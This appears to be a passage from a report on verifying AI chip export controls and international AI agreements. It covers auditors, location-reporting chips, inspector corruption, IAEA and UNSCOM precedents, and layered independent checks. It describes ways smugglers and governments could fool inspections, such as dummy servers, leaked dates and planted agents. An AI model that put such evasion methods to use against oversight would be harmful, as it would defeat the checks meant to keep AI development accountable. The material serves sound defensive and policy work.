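Each of the obvious remedies would have blocked some of the alleged methods and left others open.

| Remedy | What it would have made harder | Who would have to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor the seller cannot choose | Arranging a "friendly" auditor | Whoever assigns the auditors, and the auditor who turns up |
| Unannounced visits | Relabelling before an inspection | Everyone who knows the date |
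| Switching on sampled machines | Passing off replicas as servers | The person who draws the sample, and the seller's record of serial numbers |
| Chips that report their location | Moving real servers to China unnoticed | The chipmaker's staff who control the keys, and whoever runs the checking computers |

Random assignment and central payment, as in Gujarat, would have made a "friendly" auditor hard to arrange, but an honest auditor who counted boxes and read labels could still have approved a warehouse of replicas. Random assignment also doesn't stop the buyer from offering hospitality once the auditor arrives. Sending two auditors who learn their destination on the morning of the inspection would make such offers riskier.

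An unannounced inspection would have helped less than it seems. It would have denied Sun and the other broker the time they allegedly needed with the stickers before the December visit. But the replicas had existed since August at the latest, and a smuggler who expects surprise visits can keep them correctly labelled all year. American officials working abroad also generally need the host government's consent, as treaty inspectors do, so someone outside their agency is likely to know they are coming. If that person leaked the date, it would be as useful to a smuggler as the PCAOB's list was to KPMG.

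Switching servers on is the easiest good test. The dummies allegedly did not work, so if they were all that was left in the warehouse, trying to switch on any one of them would have exposed the fraud. A more careful smuggler would mix in some real servers. If half the servers in a warehouse of 2,000 are fake, an inspector who tests five at random has only about a 3% chance of missing every fake. If just 100 are fake, the inspector has to test nearly 60 for a 95% chance of finding one. The inspector must choose which servers to test, because a warehouse manager involved in the fraud would pick real ones.

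A running server can also report the serial numbers stored in its chips, which can't be moved to another machine with a hair dryer as labels can. The inspector can compare these numbers with the seller's shipping records to catch servers borrowed from another customer for the day. A warehouse may not have enough power to run the servers, but the inspector could take the selected ones to a test bench elsewhere, provided they stay in sight on the way. The inspector could also ask why the buyer has left such sought-after chips in boxes, though there might be an innocent reason, such as a data centre that is behind schedule.

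All of these checks come after delivery, when the chips may already be gone. In spring 2025, about $170 million of servers was allegedly leaving for China each week. A seller could ship in batches and hold back each one until somebody has seen the previous one running. This would slow deliveries to honest customers, but it would limit the loss to one batch and needs no new technology.

### Chips that report where they are

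A location check is faster than any visit. The chip holds a secret key. A computer at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the time taken limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes t seconds, the chip is at most

d = c × t ÷ 2

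away, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second.

Suppose a buyer claims to keep its servers in Jakarta, and a checking computer in the city gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is more than 2,500 kilometres from Jakarta. The buyer cannot make a distant chip look closer than it is. A slow reply proves much less, because the buyer or a congested network can delay a reply from a nearby chip.

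A chip in a box can't reply, so the rule would need a deadline after which the seller treats a chip that hasn't replied as missing and stops shipping to that buyer. With a 30-day deadline, servers that left for China in mid-May 2025 would have triggered an alarm by mid-June, two months before the audit with the dummies. Honest buyers still waiting for electricity would trigger the same alarm, and somebody would have to visit them, but the visits would at least go to buyers whose chips hadn't replied.

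The check does not stop a company in China from renting the chips over the internet while they sit in Jakarta. It also covers only chips whose hardware and software support it, and foreign customers may not want a machine that reports to an American company.

Location checks also move the insider problem to the chipmaker. An employee who copied a chip's key could let a computer in Jakarta answer for a server in Shenzhen, and inspecting the reply would not reveal the substitution. The chipmaker would need to generate each key inside the chip so that no employee sees it, and require two people to approve any change to the software that answers the checks. The chipmaker also has a commercial interest in the result, because it loses each buyer it reports. According to Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, Nvidia is reportedly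 tightening its checks on servers after the American and Taiwanese investigations. If a chipmaker ran the location checks alone, its sales staff could push to give a big customer more time after its chips stopped responding, much as Liaw and Chang allegedly did with the holds. Sending the raw replies to the Commerce Department at the same time would take that decision away from them.

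## Inspectors in proposed international AI agreements

American officials who catch a chip smuggler can call on the police and the courts, but no higher authority could enforce an agreement between governments to limit AI training. Each side would rely on inspectors to find out whether the other was complying, and the government with the strongest motive to corrupt those inspectors could use its intelligence service to do so.

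No such agreement exists yet, but researchers have published several detailed plans for checking one.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Suppose two countries agree not to train any model above a certain size until it has passed safety tests. Each declares its large data centres and, in confidence, what it uses them for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking into four tasks:

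- confirming that the chips really did the declared work
- confirming that this work obeyed the rules, for instance that the model passed its tests
- confirming that the declared chips did no other large-scale work
- confirming that there are no large groups of chips that nobody declared

A government that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, and will pick the weakest.

The third task is to check that the declared work accounts for all the available chip time. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the declared work adds up to 60 million, the missing 12 million could have kept nearly 17,000 chips busy all month. The operator may say that those chips were broken or idle, so inspectors need evidence beyond the operator's word, such as meter readings of how much power the chips drew.

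Hidden sites are the hardest part of verification. A satellite can show roughly how big a data centre is, but it may miss one that is underground or under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a country could train large models in such a place, and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal it. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build underwater, so a government that hired one would give more outsiders a chance to reveal the site.

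Nobody can directly prove that a secret site doesn't exist. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests accounting for the world's AI chips instead. The supply is limited, so each chip that inspectors find doing declared work leaves one fewer for a secret project. This requires tracking chips from the factory onwards, and the count will be wrong if a country has a secret factory.

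### Why a state is harder to check than a company

An employee who knows that a developer is cheating can go to a regulator, a court or a newspaper, but a government that is cheating may control all three. It can order every engineer, data-centre manager and chip maker in the country to tell the same false story, which is common-cause compromise on a national scale. It can also follow inspectors, search their hotel rooms and try to recruit them.

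Baker and colleagues plan for a government that makes chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users collude against the inspectors. Several of the computer security experts they interviewed said this differs from the threats they normally consider. Many inspections also need the suspected country's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its approval, and those that depend on rules about hardware.

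Whistleblowers need much more protection under an international agreement than they do in California. Encrypted messaging doesn't protect an engineer who works under a camera or whose computer the government has tampered with. Baker and colleagues would therefore require the inspected country to send relevant staff on regular visits to a nearby building secured by the inspectors. All visits would last the same amount of time, so their length wouldn't reveal who had spoken to the inspectors at length. Inside, employees could read the declarations about their own work on a screen hidden from both sides' representatives and say whether the declarations were true. Financial rewards and asylum are other possible incentives.

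Whistleblowing is more promising in large projects. Developers' papers list 287 contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. But a government can choose who takes part. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%, and if they are so loyal or frightened that each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting, it falls to 2%. An offer of asylum may not persuade an engineer whose parents would remain in the country. Baker and colleagues add that fewer people may be involved as AI takes over more of the research.

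Harack and colleagues are more doubtful. They think that in a high-stakes agreement the inspected state could hide staff who had seen a violation, or employ only people it trusts. They conclude that checks based on people are a useful parallel source of information but are less suitable as the only way to verify an agreement.

### How much the plans ask of inspectors

The simplest plans rely heavily on inspectors' honesty. Scher and Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their work describes a low-technology approach in which international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. This could start soon, but it gives a bribed inspector plenty of opportunities to cheat, since a false count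 looks the same on paper as an honest one.

Other plans limit what inspectors do. Harack and colleagues note that there are already millions of AI chips, too many for people to check repeatedly. Inspectors would instead confirm a data centre's equipment at the start, return after repairs or at the other side's request, and make random checks. Harack and colleagues are optimistic that governments would let inspectors in, because someone walking through a data centre sees the building and the cabling but very little that is secret. They warn that the systems have to withstand operators who deliberately change them.

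Baker and colleagues discuss coercion of the inspected country's staff at length, but set aside the question of which organisations should do the inspecting. They write that somebody might bribe a guard to let secrets out of a secure computing site guarded by both sides, but that a state already runs this risk in its own data centres. This addresses the inspected state's fear of spies, but the other side would worry that a bribed inspector might let a violation pass.

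One safeguard recommended for AI inspections, taken from nuclear arms control, is to have the host's representatives accompany inspectors everywhere. This makes it hard for inspectors to spy, but it may also help the host's intelligence service recruit them, because it gives the service days in their company to learn who is lonely, in debt or resentful.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a central body that could carry out challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspicious site at a party's request. The body would rely on governments' intelligence services and whistleblowers rather than its own spies, so every party would have to be able to trust one of its divisions with secrets. That division would be an obvious place for a government to plant an agent, who could warn it which of its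 sites were under suspicion. The draft also supports separate American and Chinese verification, so a corrupt official in the central body could not alone decide whether a party was complying.

Work from 2026 has not removed the need for visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as feasible today but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls to test methods for later treaties, including video inspections of data centres and accredited auditors who check how exporters vet their customers. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggest that video inspections could be deceived, because the person holding the camera chooses what to film.

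### What nuclear inspectors do about trust

The closest working model for international AI inspections is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the agency's tools one by one and considers how each might be used in AI governance.

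IAEA inspectors are employees of the agency and may not take instructions from any government. Under the standard agreement, the director general sends the country each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and the country has 30 days to accept or refuse. It can also object later. In either case, the agency has to propose someone else, and repeated refusals that obstruct inspections go to the agency's board.

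A right of refusal lets a country keep out someone it suspects of spying, and few governments would admit inspectors without it. It also lets a country remove the inspectors who know it best. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said this removed about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. A country that had recruited an inspector could also refuse that person's colleagues until the recruit was likely to get the job. An AI agreement could limit this by giving each country a fixed number of refusals a year and drawing each team by lot from the remaining inspectors.

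Much of the IAEA's equipment limits the misconduct that any one inspector can hide. The agency's traditional metal seal has a unique pattern of marks inside, which staff photograph before an inspector attaches the seal to a container. When an inspector removes the seal, colleagues at headquarters compare the marks with the photograph. An inspector who let someone open the container and then fitted a new seal would need help at headquarters to hide it.

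Between visits, cameras in housings that reveal tampering record the material. Inspectors also repeat some of the operator's measurements. They wipe surfaces with cloths to collect traces of nuclear material, and the agency can send samples from one place to laboratories in different countries without telling them where the samples came from. A bribed technician would not know which sample to falsify, and another laboratory's result could expose a false one.

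None of this physically prevents a government from cheating, but such equipment is meant to let others know when one does. When Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022, everyone knew that it had done so.

### How UN inspections in Iraq served American intelligence

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Many of its inspectors were on loan from governments. Saddam Hussein obstructed them. Harack and colleagues attribute this partly to his fear that inspections would reveal how his security forces protected him, information that foreign powers could use to attack his regime.

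The fear had some basis. In March 1999 the Washington Post, citing American government employees and documents, reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover for about three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites sent pictures to Baghdad by radio, and American technicians working on this system had hidden equipment in it that intercepted military communications. According to the report, UNSCOM's leaders did not know about this. UNSCOM had separately accepted foreign governments' help in listening to Iraqi units it thought were hiding weapons, so the boundary between inspection and espionage was already unclear.

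UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let inspectors return until November 2002. The UN employed the staff of UNSCOM's successor directly, which made them less dependent on their home governments, but the UN could not stop an intelligence service from approaching them in private.

UNSCOM's experience weakens the case for replacing unreliable inspectors with machines. The spying equipment was inside the monitoring system, and the technicians who maintained that system were the compromised insiders. A government that remembers this will want to take apart any monitoring device that a rival proposes to install in its data centres.

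### Equipment that both sides can examine

Cold War negotiators had some success with shared instruments. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the similar SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The inspectors did not have to open the missiles, and a detector reading is easier to dispute or repeat than an inspector's opinion.

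A similar check for AI could use the digital fingerprints mentioned earlier. It would work like this:

- A recorder on the data centre's network cables takes a fingerprint of each batch of data that passes, and sends only the fingerprints to the inspectors. The host keeps the data.
- Some time later, the inspectors pick a few batches at random.
- The host supplies those batches to a secure computing site that both sides guard. The computers there confirm that the fingerprints match.
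- They rerun that part of the work and check that it was what the host had declared. Only the verdict leaves the site.

If the host had falsified 1% of its records, a random sample of 300 batches would have a 95% chance of including at least one false record.

Because the host hands over the fingerprints before the inspectors choose which batches to check, a bribed inspector who leaks the choice gives the host no useful warning. A bribed inspector could still pick batches known to be clean, but the two sides can prevent that by choosing the sample together. Each side picks a secret random number and gives the other its fingerprint. Both then reveal their numbers, and a computer combines them to choose the batches. Neither side can steer the choice as long as one of them picked its number honestly.

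Both sides still need to be able to trust the recorder. Baker and colleagues suggest that they agree on one simple, public design and use the same device everywhere. The host could watch the devices being made, scan them all and take some apart. If 20 of 1,000 recorders contained hidden transmitters, dismantling 100 at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. The inspectors would put their recorders in tamper-evident cases and check a random sample.

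Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of installing three recorders, one from each side and one from a third party, and alerting everyone if their fingerprints differ. Anyone trying to falsify the record would then have to corrupt all three. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips without any processor that both sides have to trust. The recording takes place on the link between the data centre and the outside world.

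Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors run the computers in an inner room of the secure computing site while the host guards an outer room. The host would search people as they leave and restrict what information gets out. Each side would therefore use its own staff to protect what it cares about most.

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that tools of this kind could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Much of the equipment does not exist yet. In 2025, Harack and colleagues thought devices separate from the AI chips might take as little as several months of focused work, and a system for checking rules on data centres could be ready within a few years. Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around the technical layers until substantial progress was made on several unsolved problems.

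### Where somebody still has to be trusted

Chip design is the hardest problem. A designer working for one of the governments could build a hidden function into an AI chip, and inspectors cannot check the whole of a leading chip without destroying it. They can take a random sample, strip the chips layer by layer and compare them with the published design under a microscope. Someone must still confirm that the design itself contains no hidden function, and few people are qualified to do that. The United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students, according to one academic who spoke to Baker and colleagues, so an intelligence service could probably identify them all.

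Chip manufacturing offers some natural protection. Someone with industry experience told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally leaves a paper trail, needs several layers of approval and becomes known to many people in the company. That would hinder a lone engineer, but the approvers may all sign off if the government orders the change. Harack and colleagues prefer to keep the checking equipment separate from the AI chips partly for this reason. A recorder doesn't need the most advanced technology, so the two sides could make it together in an older factory.

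Chips also accept new internal software only if it is signed with the right digital key, normally the chip company's. Whoever holds that key could send out software that makes a chip misreport its work. A treaty could cancel the company's key and divide a new one among the parties using the k-of-n methods described earlier, so that every update needs both governments' agreement. But either government could then block an urgent security fix, leaving the other side's chips exposed.

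Repair may be the easiest route for a corrupt insider. If 5% of the chips in a data centre of 100,000 failed each year, technicians would replace about 14 a day, and each replacement would be a chance to remove a working chip or open a sealed case. Harack and colleagues caution that a chip which stops responding is not reliable evidence of tampering, because chips also fail on their own. Sending an inspector to witness every repair would be expensive and tedious, and a bored inspector may sign for repairs that nobody watched. One remedy would be to keep all the failed chips so that a different inspector could later check whether a random sample were really broken.

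### Three layers, or one body in charge of them

Baker and colleagues respond to these weaknesses with six "largely independent" layers. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices that record network traffic or physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

Suppose three layers each have a 50% chance of catching a violation. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance that at least one catches it is 87.5%. If one body runs all three and a government has compromised its leaders, the chance of catching the violation may be zero, because they can suppress all three findings.

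The table assumes that each body has a 10% chance of being compromised, and that a compromised body hides whatever it finds.

| Chance that each layer catches a violation | All bodies honest | One body runs all three layers | A separate body runs each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 78.8% | 83.4% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 89.9% | 99.3% |

Dividing the layers among three bodies helps only a little when the layers are weak, but it helps a great deal when they are strong, because corruption of a single body in charge of them all is then the main cause of failure. No improvement in the technology could raise the figure for one body above 90%. Even 90% is optimistic, since a government can wait to cheat until it knows it has corrupted the inspectorate.

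Layers can also fail together even when different bodies run them. A single order to lie could stop both whistleblowers and interviewees from revealing a violation. If those were two of the three layers that each had a 50% chance of catching it, only the third would still work, and the overall chance would fall from 87.5% to 50%. A layer also helps only if it covers the violation, so recorders in declared data centres will not find a secret data centre.

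An agreement could therefore give the layers to bodies that answer to different governments. The American and Chinese services in MIRI's draft would each have a strong motive to catch violations by the other country, but little reason to report violations by their own. Baker and colleagues expect states to trust a neutral organisation more readily, but it would lack the great powers' intelligence. Harack and colleagues note that a government with such intelligence may keep quiet about a violation because revealing the evidence would expose its source.

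More inspection bodies also mean more false alarms, including deliberate ones from an inspector whose government wants an excuse to leave the agreement. If each of three bodies has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, there is a 14% chance that at least one will. Requiring two of the three to agree would make false alarms rare, but if each body has a 50% chance of catching a real violation, it would also cut the overall chance of catching one from 87.5% to 50%. It would be better to let any one body start an investigation and require agreement only for a penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in steps, from a request for an explanation to more intensive inspections and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the suspected chips.
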